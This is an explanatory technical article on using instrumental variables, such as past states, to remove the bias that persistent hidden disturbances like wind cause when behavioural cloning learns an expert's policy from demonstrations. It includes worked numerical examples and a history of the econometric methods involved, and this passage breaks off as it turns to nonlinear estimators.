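# Instrumental variables for learning an expert's policy from demonstrations with persistent noise

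## How a lasting disturbance misleads a learner that copies an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when the behaviour they want, such as driving a car or flying a drone, is easier to demonstrate than to define as rules or a score to maximise. Most methods treat each recorded action as what the expert meant to do, apart from small errors that average out. That assumption fails when something missing from the record, such as wind, pushes the same way for several moments in a row. The push alters the expert's actions and the situations that follow. A program that fits actions to situations then learns a distorted version of the expert's rule, and more data of the same kind does not help. Since 2022 researchers have tried to remove the distortion with instrumental variables, a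 technique economists devised to separate cause from correlation.

### Copying by regression

The field describes behaviour in discrete time steps. The state s(t) describes the situation at step t, for example a drone's position. The action a(t) is what the drone does at that step, for example the heading it takes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the expert policy, π_E, gives the action the expert intends in each state. A demonstration is a recording of an expert's states and actions in order.

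Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations, is ordinary regression of recorded actions on recorded states. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps. The engineer collects demonstrations, picks a family of functions (straight lines, or neural networks of some size), picks a measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusts the function to make the gap over the whole dataset as small as possible. If the measure is squared error, and the data and the function family are rich enough, the result is the average recorded action at each state, written E[a|s], the expected action given state s.

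Behavioural cloning is old and crude, but Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as relying mainly on it and closely related methods. They also hypothesise that human demonstrations are strongly correlated from one moment to the next, and that the scripted data in earlier simulated benchmarks often lacks this property. Such correlation could come from persistent intentions, such as reaching for a cup, as well as from hidden disturbances, so it is not evidence that hidden disturbances are common in robot data. But it does mean that a learner should not assume that the deviations at neighbouring steps are unrelated.

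A lasting disturbance distorts the estimate of the expert's policy before the learned policy runs, even in the states the expert visited, where demonstrations are plentiful. Textbooks usually warn about a different weakness of cloning, covariate shift. Small errors add up when the learned policy runs on its own, and the robot drifts into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. The standard remedy for covariate shift, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, is to let the robot run, ask the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrain.

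### Seeing a state and being put there

The standard example comes from *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022). A pilot demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. The state is the quadcopter's position, and the recorded action is the heading it actually took, not the heading the pilot intended. If a wind from the right pushes the quadcopter left of the line and keeps blowing, the next recorded heading will also be further left than the pilot wanted. Over many flights, positions on the left go together with headings that correct too little or veer further left, because the wind causes both.

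Wind is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded variable that affects both the input and the output of a regression. The literature calls it temporally correlated noise because it disturbs the actions and lasts over several steps. Swamy (2022) explains in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, a plain-language account of the work, that the noise changes the apparent slope of the line the learner is trying to fit. At test time the learner flies with that wrong slope, the wind pushes it as it pushed the pilot, and it swerves more than the pilot did.

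A good deal hangs on what the logger stores. Had it stored the position of the pilot's control stick, the wind would still have moved the craft around but would not have entered the recorded action, and plain regression would have found the pilot's rule. (This supposes that the pilot reacts to position only. A pilot who feels the gust and steers against it has private information, which is a further problem.)

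The learner's error can be described with the do-operator, which causal inference uses to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a farmer's lawn sprinkler and the slipperiness of the pavement. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes therefore gives the farmer evidence about the season, and so about the rain and the pavement. If the farmer instead sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the setting gives no evidence about the season. Conditioning on d means selecting the occasions on which d happened to occur, while conditioning on do(d) means asking what follows when someone sets d. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these seeing and doing, and they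 class supervised learning, which includes cloning, as seeing.

For the quadcopter the two quantities are E[a|s], the average action recorded at position s, and E[a|do(s)], the average action if someone had picked up the pilot's craft and placed it at s regardless of the wind. The second is the interventional policy. If the recorded action is the intended action plus noise that averages zero, then

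E[a|s] = π_E(s) + E[noise|s]

E[a|do(s)] = π_E(s).

The leftover term E[noise|s] is the average wind noise given the craft's position. Placing the craft by hand makes its position independent of the wind, so the term drops to zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap between the cloned policy and the interventional one is exactly this term. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) write out the same sum for a learner that sees the whole history of the flight. The sum still includes the average noise given that history, because past states and actions contain information about the noise.

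Swamy and colleagues list three other situations with the same structure:

- In product pricing, demand is the state and the seller chooses a profit margin, but the data show the price, which also contains the cost of raw materials.
- In intensive care, the symptoms are the state and the doctor forms an intent to treat, but the data show who received treatment, which an accompanying condition such as a fever also influences.
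- In shared control of a machine, the user intends one action and the data show the executed one, after an assistance system has altered it.

These cases are illustrations, but they have some support. The paper traces the wind case to helicopter experiments reported in 2003 and cites earlier observations related to the pricing and hospital cases. All of its own tests are in simulation, so the size of the error in real demonstrations remains an open question.

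### A worked example

A system with one number for its state is enough to show the size of the effect. Let the state be the distance from the line the expert wants to follow, and let each action add to it:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t).

The expert intends to cancel half of the distance at every step, so π_E(s) = −0.5 s. The executed and recorded action includes a disturbance:

a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1).

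The u terms are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Each draw affects two successive actions, like a gust of wind that lasts for two steps. This is the 2022 model of Swamy and colleagues with the simplest possible dynamics.

Substituting the action into the first equation gives the motion of the state under the expert:

s(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1).

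The state and the disturbance at step t share the draw u(t−1). Shifting the last equation back by one step gives s(t) = 0.5 s(t−1) + u(t−1) + u(t−2). Here u(t−1) has weight one, and u(t) does not appear because it has not been drawn yet. The covariance of state and disturbance (the average product of their deviations from their means, positive when they tend to move in the same direction) is therefore the variance of u(t−1), which is 1.

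The variance of the state follows. Once the system has settled, the variance V is the same at every step, so

V = 0.25 V + 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.

The first term comes from the half of the state that carries over, the 2 is the variance of the disturbance, and the last term comes from the correlation between state and disturbance. So 0.75 V = 3, and V = 4.

The regression slope is the covariance of state and action divided by the variance of the state. The covariance is −0.5 × 4 + 1 = −1, and dividing by the variance of 4 gives a slope of −0.25. Behavioural cloning therefore learns to correct a quarter of the distance at each step, although the expert corrects half. At s = 4 the expert intends −2, but the average recorded action is −1 because the disturbance averages +1 when the state is 4.

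The usual diagnostics don't reveal this problem. The cloned rule predicts the recorded actions better than the expert's true rule does, with a mean squared error of 1.75 against 2. It would also predict held-out demonstrations better, and a larger dataset would only make the estimate of −0.25 more precise. That value is right for forecasting the next recorded action but wrong for choosing how to act.

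To see what acting on it costs, let the cloned policy run under the same kind of disturbance. The state now follows

s(t+1) = 0.75 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1),

and the covariance with the disturbance is again 1. The variance solves V = 0.5625 V + 2 + 1.5, which gives V = 8, twice the expert's 4. The clone has built the average past wind into its commands, and then the real wind blows on top. Its flights do not even look like the recorded ones. An observer who regressed the clone's executed actions on its states would find a slope of −0.125, where the expert's flights gave −0.25. A second learner trained on the first one's flights would inherit that −0.125, and each further generation would halve the correction again.

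Cloning can also learn too strong a correction. If each draw pushed one way at first and the opposite way a step later, making the noise u(t) − u(t−1), the covariance would be −1 and the learned correction would be −1.25. Wind that keeps blowing the same way makes the learned correction too weak.

### Which disturbances do harm

The covariance differs from zero only if the disturbance affects the state and part of it is still present in the next action.

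Take away the first. Suppose a faulty sensor adds u(t) + u(t−1) to the log of actions while the craft itself executes exactly what the expert intended, and let unrelated knocks with variance 3 keep the state moving. The state variance is again 4 and the logged error is as persistent as before, but it never touches the position. Its covariance with the state is zero, and cloning recovers −0.5. The estimate is merely noisier, and more data cures that. (Errors in the log of *states* are another matter and do bias a regression.)

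Now suppose the craft executes the disturbance, but a fresh one is drawn at every step. The push at step t moves the state at step t+1 but does not persist, so that state and the next action share no noise. Cloning again recovers −0.5. Engineers sometimes add this sort of noise on purpose. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) defines it as noise whose values are independent of each other and of the states and actions. Intuitively, the paper explains, it helps because it knocks the expert slightly off course, so the data cover the states around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that adding such noise can prevent errors from compounding. On a simulated running robot, they found a large gain from it, on par with more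 elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. Their procedure also gives the learner the expert's intended action to copy, without the noise, which is not available when the disturbance is wind.

In the equations of the 2022 model, the noise enters the executed action, not just the record of it. The action moves the state, so the state and the next action share a noise term. The wording of the literature can obscure this. Swamy and colleagues speak of "corrupted" recordings, and Shao and colleagues at one point describe the 2022 noise as affecting the recorded demonstrations but not the dynamics, which sounds like the faulty sensor. Shao and colleagues state in a footnote that their own framework lets noise alter the action actually taken, with noise that only perturbs the records as a special case.

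Persistent noise comes in two kinds, and the difference matters for any method that uses past data to correct for the noise. The disturbance in the running example has a finite noise horizon, the number of steps after which it is independent of its earlier values. Here the horizon is 2, since u(t) + u(t−1) and u(t−2) + u(t−3) have no draw in common. Shao and colleagues similarly build the disturbances in their experiments by averaging the latest k independent draws, which gives a horizon of k. While collecting driving demonstrations for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) sometimes deliberately added a push to the steering that rose and fell over 0.5 to 2 seconds and then stopped.

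Each value of autoregressive noise is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a fresh shock, so the correlation between values j steps apart is ρ to the power j, which shrinks as j grows but never reaches zero. With ρ = 0.5, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, as in the running example. Two steps apart, the correlation is 0.25, compared with zero in the running example, and ten steps apart it is about 0.001. The table compares the cases, each with a disturbance of variance 2.

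| Disturbance | Variance of the state | Covariance with the state | Slope that cloning learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the action log only, u(t) + u(t−1) | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Executed, fresh at every step | 2.67 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Executed, u(t) + u(t−1) | 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Executed, autoregressive with ρ = 0.5 | 4.44 | 1.33 | −0.2 |

The choice between the two persistent kinds of noise makes little difference for cloning, but it may matter a lot for a repair. Shao and colleagues point out that if the noise can be correlated across all time steps, nobody can tell the expert's intended actions from the disturbance, so they assume a finite horizon. Shao's doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), keeps the assumption. Both works justify it with the example of wind, whose influence diminishes over time. But the influence of autoregressive noise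 also diminishes, and a finite horizon requires that influence to end after a fixed number of steps. The length of the horizon is also not obvious in practice. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, give the example of a driver whose distraction spans several encounters in traffic.

### What the learner should aim for

The learner cannot see the wind, so it cannot reproduce the recorded actions one by one, and the running example shows why it should not reproduce their average either. Swamy and colleagues propose that it should take the action the expert would name for the current state if asked, given the same information as the learner. This is the intended action π_E(s), without the disturbance, which is −0.5 s in the running example. A learner that finds this rule and runs under the original disturbance has a state variance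 of 4, the same as the expert.

The learner aims to copy the expert's policy, whether or not that policy is good. In this system, a controller that cancelled the whole distance at every step would hold the variance at 2, but finding it is a control problem and requires knowing that the expert wanted small distances.

Learning what the expert intended also helps when conditions change. In still air, the expert's rule takes a craft that starts 8 units off the line to 4, 2 and then 1, while the clone takes it to 6, 4.5 and then about 3.4. Swamy and colleagues remark that on a less windy day, a learner with the right rule would probably fly straighter than the pilot it learned from. They add that any general guarantee of this kind requires the demonstrations to cover the states that the learner reaches under the new noise.

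A learner could get the intended action by asking the expert, but in many domains no expert is available and the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. Single state-action pairs from those recordings are not enough to recover the intended action. Suppose a second expert really intends −0.25 s and suffers only fresh noise, with variance 1.75. That expert's states have variance 4, the regression slope is −0.25, and the variance around the line is 1.75, all as in the running example. If the draws follow a bell curve, the learner cannot tell the two experts apart from single state-action pairs, however many it has. It can do so from longer stretches of the record, because the covariance between states two steps apart is 1.5 for the first expert and 2.25 for the second.

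## What makes an instrument valid, and when a past value qualifies: econometrics from 1928 to the 2010s

Economists met the same problem when they used market records of price and quantity sold to estimate how buyers respond to price. A regression of quantity on price is biased when demand rises for an unrecorded reason, because higher demand raises both the price and the quantity. The unrecorded demand confounds this regression as the wind confounds the pilot's data.

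The American economist Philip Wright published a solution in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) describes how he modelled supply and demand and used weather conditions to estimate how demand responds to price. Bad weather shrinks the harvest without changing what buyers want, so if they buy less on average in bad years, they are responding to the higher price. Suppose, with invented figures, that in bad years the price is 10 per cent higher than in good years and the quantity sold is 5 per cent lower. Dividing −5 by 10 gives −0.5, meaning that a price rise of 1 per cent cuts purchases by half a per cent. Wright's appendix also shows that a variable that shifts demand but not supply gives the slope of the supply curve, according to *The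 History of IV Regression*, a page on the website of the Harvard economist James Stock.

Some scholars have credited the appendix to Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist whose mathematics it partly uses. Stock and Trebbi examined the question in 2003, and Abbring and colleagues report that an analysis of writing style suggests the father wrote the appendix.

### Three conditions

In Wright's market, the weather is an instrument, meaning a variable that predicts the input, is independent of the confounder, and affects the output only through the input. Economists call these conditions relevance, independence and exclusion.

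Relevance fails if the weather hardly affects the harvest, as with a crop grown under glass. Independence fails if the instrument is correlated with the confounder. A tax on producers also shifts supply, but if the government raises it in boom years, high taxes coincide with high demand. Exclusion fails if the instrument affects the output by a second route. If people eat less butter in hot weather, a heatwave reduces purchases at any given price, and the analyst will wrongly attribute that reduction to the price.

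Researchers can check relevance from the data, which contain both the instrument and the input. Independence and exclusion involve the confounder, which is missing from the data, so researchers have to justify them mainly from knowledge of how the data arose. The statistical tests described below can help only a little.

In the running example, where a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1), the previous state s(t−1) meets all three conditions. It is relevant because half of it carries over into s(t). It is independent of the disturbance at step t, u(t) + u(t−1), because it contains only the draws up to u(t−2). The expert reacts only to the current distance, so s(t−1) affects the action only through s(t).

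### From the conditions to an estimate

Write the relationship as y = βx + e, where x is the input, y the output and e everything else, including the confounder. Take the covariance of both sides with the instrument z:

Cov(z, y) = β Cov(z, x) + Cov(z, e).

Independence and exclusion make the last term zero. Relevance makes Cov(z, x) different from zero, so it is possible to divide by it:

β = Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, x).

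This is the ratio estimator, and Wright's −5 divided by 10 has the same form. In the running example, it divides Cov(s(t−1), a(t)) by Cov(s(t−1), s(t)). The state equation s(t) = 0.5 s(t−1) + u(t−1) + u(t−2) gives Cov(s(t−1), s(t)) = 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, where the 1 comes from the draw u(t−2) that s(t−1) and s(t) share. For the action, Cov(s(t−1), a(t)) = −0.5 × 3 + 0 = −1.5, where the 0 appears because s(t−1) is independent of the noise in a(t). The ratio is −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, which is the expert's rule. Replacing the instrument with s(t) gives ordinary regression again, −1 / 4 = −0.25.

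The ratio also distinguishes the two experts who looked identical in single state-action pairs. For the expert who really intends −0.25 s and has only fresh noise, the covariances are −0.75 and 3, so the ratio is −0.25.

With a single instrument, two-stage least squares gives the same answer as the ratio, using two regressions. The first regresses the input on the instrument to predict the input. Here the slope is 3/4, so the predicted state is 0.75 s(t−1), with variance 2.25. The second regresses the output on that prediction. The covariance of the predicted state with the action is 0.75 × −1.5 = −1.125, and −1.125 / 2.25 is again −0.5. The method works because the prediction does not depend on u(t−1), the draw that links the real state to the action. Swamy and colleagues describe the confounder as "washed out" by the first stage. The method also handles several instruments, which the first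 stage combines into one prediction.

The instrument's estimate is less precise than cloning's because it uses only the part of the state that the instrument predicts. With one step from each of 100 separate flights and normally distributed draws, cloning gives −0.25 with a standard error of about 0.07, and the instrument gives −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09.

When a condition fails, the same arithmetic still returns a number. The ratio then estimates

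β + Cov(z, e) / Cov(z, x).

If each gust lasts three steps instead of two, the disturbance is u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2). The draw u(t−2) is also part of s(t−1), which breaks independence. The ratio becomes −0.34, which is closer to the correct −0.5 than cloning's −0.16 but still wrong. Using s(t−2) as the instrument restores −0.5. If the gust lasts two steps but the pilot also reacts a little to the previous position, intending −0.5 s(t) − 0.1 s(t−1), exclusion fails and the ratio using s(t−1) becomes −0.64. Relevance would fail if the expert cancelled the whole distance at every step, because no part of s(t−2) would remain in s(t), making s(t−2) useless as an instrument.

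### Weak instruments

A weak instrument predicts the input poorly, so the ratio has a small denominator. In the running example, the covariance with the current state halves with each further step back, from 3 for s(t−1) to 1.5 for s(t−2) and 0.375 for s(t−4). With 100 flights, the sampling error of the last covariance is about 0.4, so the estimated denominator can easily be near zero or negative, and the ratio can then take almost any value.

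A small denominator also magnifies the error that arises when the instrument covaries slightly with the disturbance. A covariance of just 0.1 would produce an error in the slope of 0.03 for an instrument as strong as s(t−1). For one as weak as s(t−4), the error would be 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 from cloning with no instrument.

Economists measure strength with the first-stage F statistic, which compares how well the instruments predict the input with how well useless instruments would appear to predict it by chance. Useless instruments give an F of about 1. In the running example with 100 flights, s(t−1) gives about 130 and s(t−4) about 2. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, showed that the usual large-sample formulas can mislead when instruments are weak, even in large datasets. The rule of thumb that an F below 10 suggests weak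 instruments comes from their article. Stock and Yogo (2005), in *Testing for Weak Instruments in Linear IV Regression*, replaced the single figure with thresholds that depend on the number of instruments and on how much error the analyst will accept. With one instrument, F must exceed about 16 for a test meant to give 5 per cent false alarms to give no more than 10 per cent.

More recent advice is stricter, but disputed. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022), in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, calculated that the usual 5 per cent test keeps false rejections to 5 per cent only if F exceeds about 105. Angrist and Kolesár (2024), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, replied that with a single instrument the usual intervals are badly wrong only when confounding is very strong. Anderson and Rubin's (1949) method avoids the dispute because it is valid at any instrument strength. The analyst picks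 a candidate slope, subtracts its predictions from the recorded outputs, and checks whether the remainder correlates with the instrument. In the running example, a slope of −0.5 leaves only the disturbance, which has no covariance with s(t−1). A slope of −0.25 leaves a covariance of −0.75, so the test rejects it given enough data. When the instrument is weak, the test accepts a wide range of slopes, which correctly reflects the uncertainty.

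### Lags as instruments in panel data

Wright's weather came from outside the market. Economists often have no such variable and look for one in the history of their own data. They developed this idea furthest for panels, datasets that follow many units, such as firms, over a few periods. Roodman (2009), in *How to do xtabond2*, a guide to the software, explains the reasoning. Let y(i, t) be the employment of firm i in year t, and suppose

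y(i, t) = α y(i, t−1) + m(i) + v(i, t).

Here α measures how much of last year's employment persists, m(i) is a permanent trait of the firm that nobody recorded, and v(i, t) is a yearly shock. A firm with a high m employs many people every year. Ordinary regression credits last year's employment with the effect of m, and the estimate of α comes out too high. Subtracting the previous year's equation removes m:

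y(i, t) − y(i, t−1) = α [y(i, t−1) − y(i, t−2)] + v(i, t) − v(i, t−1).

But the shock v(i, t−1) is now part of both the input and the error. Anderson and Hsiao, in papers from 1981 and 1982, proposed y(i, t−2) as an instrument because it is part of the input and predates both shocks in the error.

The argument requires that the shocks be uncorrelated from year to year. If v(i, t−1) is correlated with v(i, t−2), which is part of the instrument y(i, t−2), then the instrument is correlated with the error and independence fails, as with the three-step gust. The analyst then has to start with the third lag, or go further back if the correlation spans two years.

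Arellano and Bond (1991) are famous for an estimator that uses all the valid lags as instruments, but Roodman traces those instruments to earlier work and credits Arellano and Bond with a test for persistent shocks. The test checks for correlation between residuals of the differenced equation. Neighbouring residuals correlate even if the shocks don't persist, because v(i, t) − v(i, t−1) and v(i, t−1) − v(i, t−2) share the shock v(i, t−1). Residuals two years apart share no shock, so if they correlate, the shocks persist and the second lag is not a valid instrument.

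Roodman's worked example, which uses data on 140 British firms from 1976 to 1984, shows how unstable the estimates can be even when the theory is sound. Ordinary regression puts the coefficient on last year's employment at 1.04, which is too high for the reason given above. Giving each firm its own constant yields 0.73, which is too low, so a good estimate should lie between these two values or close to them. Anderson and Hsiao's instrument gives 2.31, with a standard error of 1.97. Adding more lags as instruments in two-stage least squares gives 0.27. Arellano and Bond's estimator, which allows for the correlation that differencing creates, gives 0.69, and treating wages and capital as confounded too raises it to 0.82. The residuals two years apart show no sign of correlation.

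Arellano and Bond's check also works on demonstrations. Subtracting the estimated policy from the recorded actions leaves an estimate of the disturbance. In the running example, this remainder should have a correlation of 0.5 with its value one step earlier and none with its value two steps earlier. A correlation at two steps would be evidence against using s(t−1) as an instrument, because s(t−1) contains the disturbance of step t−2. A bad instrument also weakens this evidence, because the wrong slope it produces absorbs some of the disturbance. With the three-step gust, the true disturbance has a correlation of 0.33 at two steps, but the remainders computed from the faulty estimate of −0.34 have a correlation of only 0.18. Correlations that small are hard to detect. Roodman reports that in Arellano and Bond's simulations, with 100 units and 7 periods, the test detected a correlation of 0.2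 only half the time.

Blundell and Bond (1998) showed that the differenced panel estimator performs poorly when a series is close to a random walk, because past levels then contain little information about future changes. This problem does not arise for a learner that regresses actions on the state without differencing. The past state then has to predict the current level, which it does better when the state changes slowly.

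Panels also mix units that respond differently, as a dataset of flights by several pilots might. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Linear Dynamic* (2024) derives conditions under which lagged instruments estimate a positively weighted average of the individual effects. Without such conditions, some units could receive negative weights, and the result may not describe a typical unit.

### Tests with more instruments than unknowns

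A dataset with several valid lags has more instruments than coefficients to estimate. Each instrument gives its own ratio, and in a finite sample the ratios differ. The generalised method of moments, which Arellano and Bond's estimator uses, finds the coefficients that jointly bring the covariances between the instruments and the errors as close to zero as possible. Two-stage least squares is a special case of this method.

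The Sargan-Hansen test compares the combined size of the remaining covariances with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each surplus instrument. If every instrument is valid, these covariances should be no larger than chance allows. Hansen's 1982 version drops Sargan's 1958 assumption that the errors have equal variance and are unrelated to each other. In the running example, s(t−1) gives −1.5 / 3 and s(t−2) gives −0.75 / 1.5, both −0.5, so the instruments should pass the test. With the three-step gust, the same two instruments give estimates of −0.34 and −0.5. Given enough flights, the test will reject, but the rejection alone does not identify the bad instrument.

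The test is impossible with one instrument and one coefficient, because the estimator sets the only covariance to exactly zero whether or not the instrument is valid.

The test also cannot detect instruments that are wrong in the same way. Suppose the quadcopter carries two position sensors with independent errors, and an analyst uses both readings of the current position as instruments for s(t). Both readings contain the gust u(t−1). Each has a covariance of −1 with the action and 4 with the state, so both give −0.25, the same wrong answer as cloning. However much data the analyst collects, the test will reject no more often than its normal rate of false alarms. Lags of the same variable can have this problem because they tend to fail for a common reason, the persistence of one disturbance.

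Using too many instruments biases the estimate. Roodman (2007), in *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments*, explains that with as many instruments as observations, the first stage fits perfectly and the second stage reproduces ordinary regression. Bias appears with far fewer instruments. In one of Roodman's simulations, with 100 units, 5 periods and a true coefficient of 0.80, the average estimate rose from 0.80 with 5 instruments to 0.86 with 10. Windmeijer (2005) found that cutting 28 instruments to 13 reduced the bias by 40 per cent in a similar setting. Having many instruments also reduces the power of the Hansen test, which can then return a perfect-looking p-value of 1.000. Roodman warns that standard software easily produces invalid results that still pass. A learner with long recordings could use dozens of past states as instruments, but the risk of bias and of misleading test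 results is a good reason to use only a few.

### The case against lags

Many researchers lag a variable with much less care. Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, found 77 articles with lagged explanatory variables in leading political science journals in 2014. In 54 of them, researchers either lagged the variable to escape confounding or gave no reason. They mostly regressed y(t) on x(t−1) instead of x(t), reasoning that the present cannot cause the past. Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables to Avoid Simultaneity*, had criticised this substitution for the case where x and y cause each other. According to a blog post by Bellemare, Reed recommended using the lag as an instrument instead. Wang and Bellemare (2019) examined that recommendation in the working paper *Lagged Variables as Instruments* and counted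 21 articles that used lags this way in six top economics journals between 2013 and 2018.

Both critiques use the same basic model. With w for the hidden confounder, and leaving out the independent shock in each equation, it is

y(t) = β x(t) + w(t)

x(t) = λ x(t−1) + k w(t)

w(t) = ρ w(t−1).

The confounder w(t) is autoregressive noise with persistence ρ. The input x(t) has persistence λ, and k measures how strongly the confounder affects it. The previous input x(t−1) contains w(t−1), which is correlated with w(t) unless ρ is zero. Using the previous input as an instrument therefore moves the confounding back one period but doesn't remove it. If C is the covariance of x and w, and V is the variance of x, the ordinary regression estimate is off by C / V, and the lagged-instrument estimate is off by ρC / (λV + kρC).

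The simulations followed 100 units for 50 periods, with 100 repetitions for each setting. The true effect β was 0 or 2, k was 0.5 or 2, λ was fixed at 0.5, and ρ ranged from 0 to 0.9. The two papers' formulas give the following errors for β = 2, k = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, when the shocks to x and w have variance 1. The error of the substituted lag is relative to βλ = 1, the part of the effect one could hope to find a period later.

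| Persistence of the confounder, ρ | Error of ordinary regression | Error with x(t−1) substituted | Error with x(t−1) as instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.84 |

Bellemare and colleagues found that the substituted lag had a higher root mean square error than ordinary regression once ρ passed 0.5, or 0.25 when k was 2. Arellano and Bond's estimator did better than the substituted lag but was still biased. In separate simulations where x and y caused each other, an instrument from outside the system recovered the true effect every time.

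The lagged instrument does better in this basic model than its reputation suggests. It beats ordinary regression whenever the input is more persistent than the confounder (λ greater than ρ), and often when it is not. In the table's setting, it does worse only when ρ is above roughly 0.7. Wang and Bellemare derive the λ > ρ condition clearly but reverse it when they summarize their simulations. Their derivation of the root mean square error also omits the sampling variance of the instrumental estimate, so it understates the instrument's error in small samples. Their most worrying result is for the case where x has no effect. As ρ rises, the probability that the lagged instrument leads the researcher to report an effect approaches 1, because even a modest bias is statistically significant with 5,000 observations.

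Wang and Bellemare then consider two cases where the lag violates the exclusion restriction: x(t−1) affects y(t) directly, or it affects the confounder. The lagged instrument gives more biased estimates than ordinary regression, and false findings become nearly certain. Both violations could occur in flight. A pilot may react to the previous position as well as the current one, for instance to judge speed, and the wind may depend on where the craft is if one side of the course is sheltered.

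Papers differ on when a lag is an acceptable instrument. Bellemare and colleagues accept x(t−1) as a valid instrument for x(t) under hidden confounding if the input is persistent and the confounder is not, a requirement they call "no dynamics among unobservables". Without hidden confounding, they also accept a lag in some cases where the timing of cause and effect is known, such as when the effect takes exactly one period and there is no influence in the other direction. Wang and Bellemare consider the absence of dynamics among unobservables so implausible that they advise avoiding lagged instruments, or at least presenting them only alongside another method.

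Taken literally, the requirement would rule out the running example, where the disturbance persists, but the timing there is different. In the critics' model, the confounder affects the input in the same period, so x(t−1) already contains w(t−1), and a single period of persistence makes it invalid as an instrument. In flight, the disturbance at step t−1 first affects the state at step t. The previous state therefore contains only disturbances up to step t−2, and is still valid when the noise has a horizon of two steps. It is invalid when the horizon is longer, which includes the critics' own case of autoregressive noise, because that noise persists indefinitely.

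Bellemare and colleagues call their requirement untestable because a test would need data on the confounder. Arellano and Bond's test is only a partial exception, since it needs residuals from a sound estimate, and therefore an instrument that is already valid. An analyst who trusts a long lag can use it to test shorter ones, but that trust has to come from knowledge of the disturbance. An engineer might learn about gusts from a wind gauge, but a political scientist has no comparable measure of the pressures that drive a government.

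### The same idea in control and reinforcement learning

Control engineers met the problem in system identification, the estimation of a machine's equations of motion from its recorded inputs and outputs. If the next output depends on the last one and the disturbance persists, the last output contains part of the current disturbance, and least squares is biased. A standard remedy, described in Söderström and Stoica's *Instrumental Variable Methods for System Identification* (1983), is to use earlier inputs as instruments. In an open-loop experiment, the engineer chooses those inputs and can make them independent of the disturbance, so their validity is easier to justify than that of instruments in economics. When a controller or a pilot sets the inputs in response to the outputs, past inputs contain past disturbances, which are correlated with the current one. An outside signal, such as a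 varying target that the controller has to follow, can then serve as the instrument.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Bradtke and Barto (1996) used an instrument in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*. Their aim was to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward to expect from it onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the value is a linear function θ f(s) of known features f, this suggests regressing the reward on f(s(t)) − γ f(s(t+1)) to find θ. But the recorded next state differs by luck from the average next state. That luck is part of the input and also of the error, so ordinary regression is biased. The current features f(s(t)) are settled before the luck occurs, and they predict the input,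 so they qualify as an instrument. The ratio estimator then becomes

θ = Σ f(s(t)) r(t) / Σ f(s(t)) [f(s(t)) − γ f(s(t+1))],

with matrices in place of the division when there are several features. The confounding here lasts for a single transition, so the instrument need not reach far back.

*Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning* (Hefny, Downey and Gordon, 2015) applies two-stage regression to systems whose true state is unobserved. It represents the state by predictions of future observations. Consecutive windows of future observations overlap and share noise, so regressing one on the other gives a biased model of the dynamics. The first stage therefore predicts both windows from the history before them, using any regression method, including nonlinear ones. The second stage fits the dynamics as a linear map between these predictions. The map is linear because the predictions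 are averages, and a nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function.

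## Fitting nonlinear functions with instruments, 2003 to 2020

Two-stage least squares works for a linear policy because fitting one requires only the average state at each value of the instrument. For a nonlinear policy, the average state is not enough, and the method can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Neural networks represent nonlinear policies, so fitting them with an instrument requires another method.

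Suppose the pilot in the running example also works a second control, which does not move the craft sideways. The pilot intends to set it to −0.05 s³, but the same disturbance, u(t) + u(t−1), enters the recorded setting. The draws follow a bell curve. If the previous state was z, the current state has mean m = 0.75 z and variance 1.75. The average of its cube is m³ + 5.25 m, where the second term is three times the variance times the mean. A learner that regresses the setting on m³, the cube of the predicted state, attributes the effect of the second term to the cube and gets a coefficient of −0.073. Plain regression on the cube of the recorded state gives −0.0375, so using the instrument this way nearly doubles the error.

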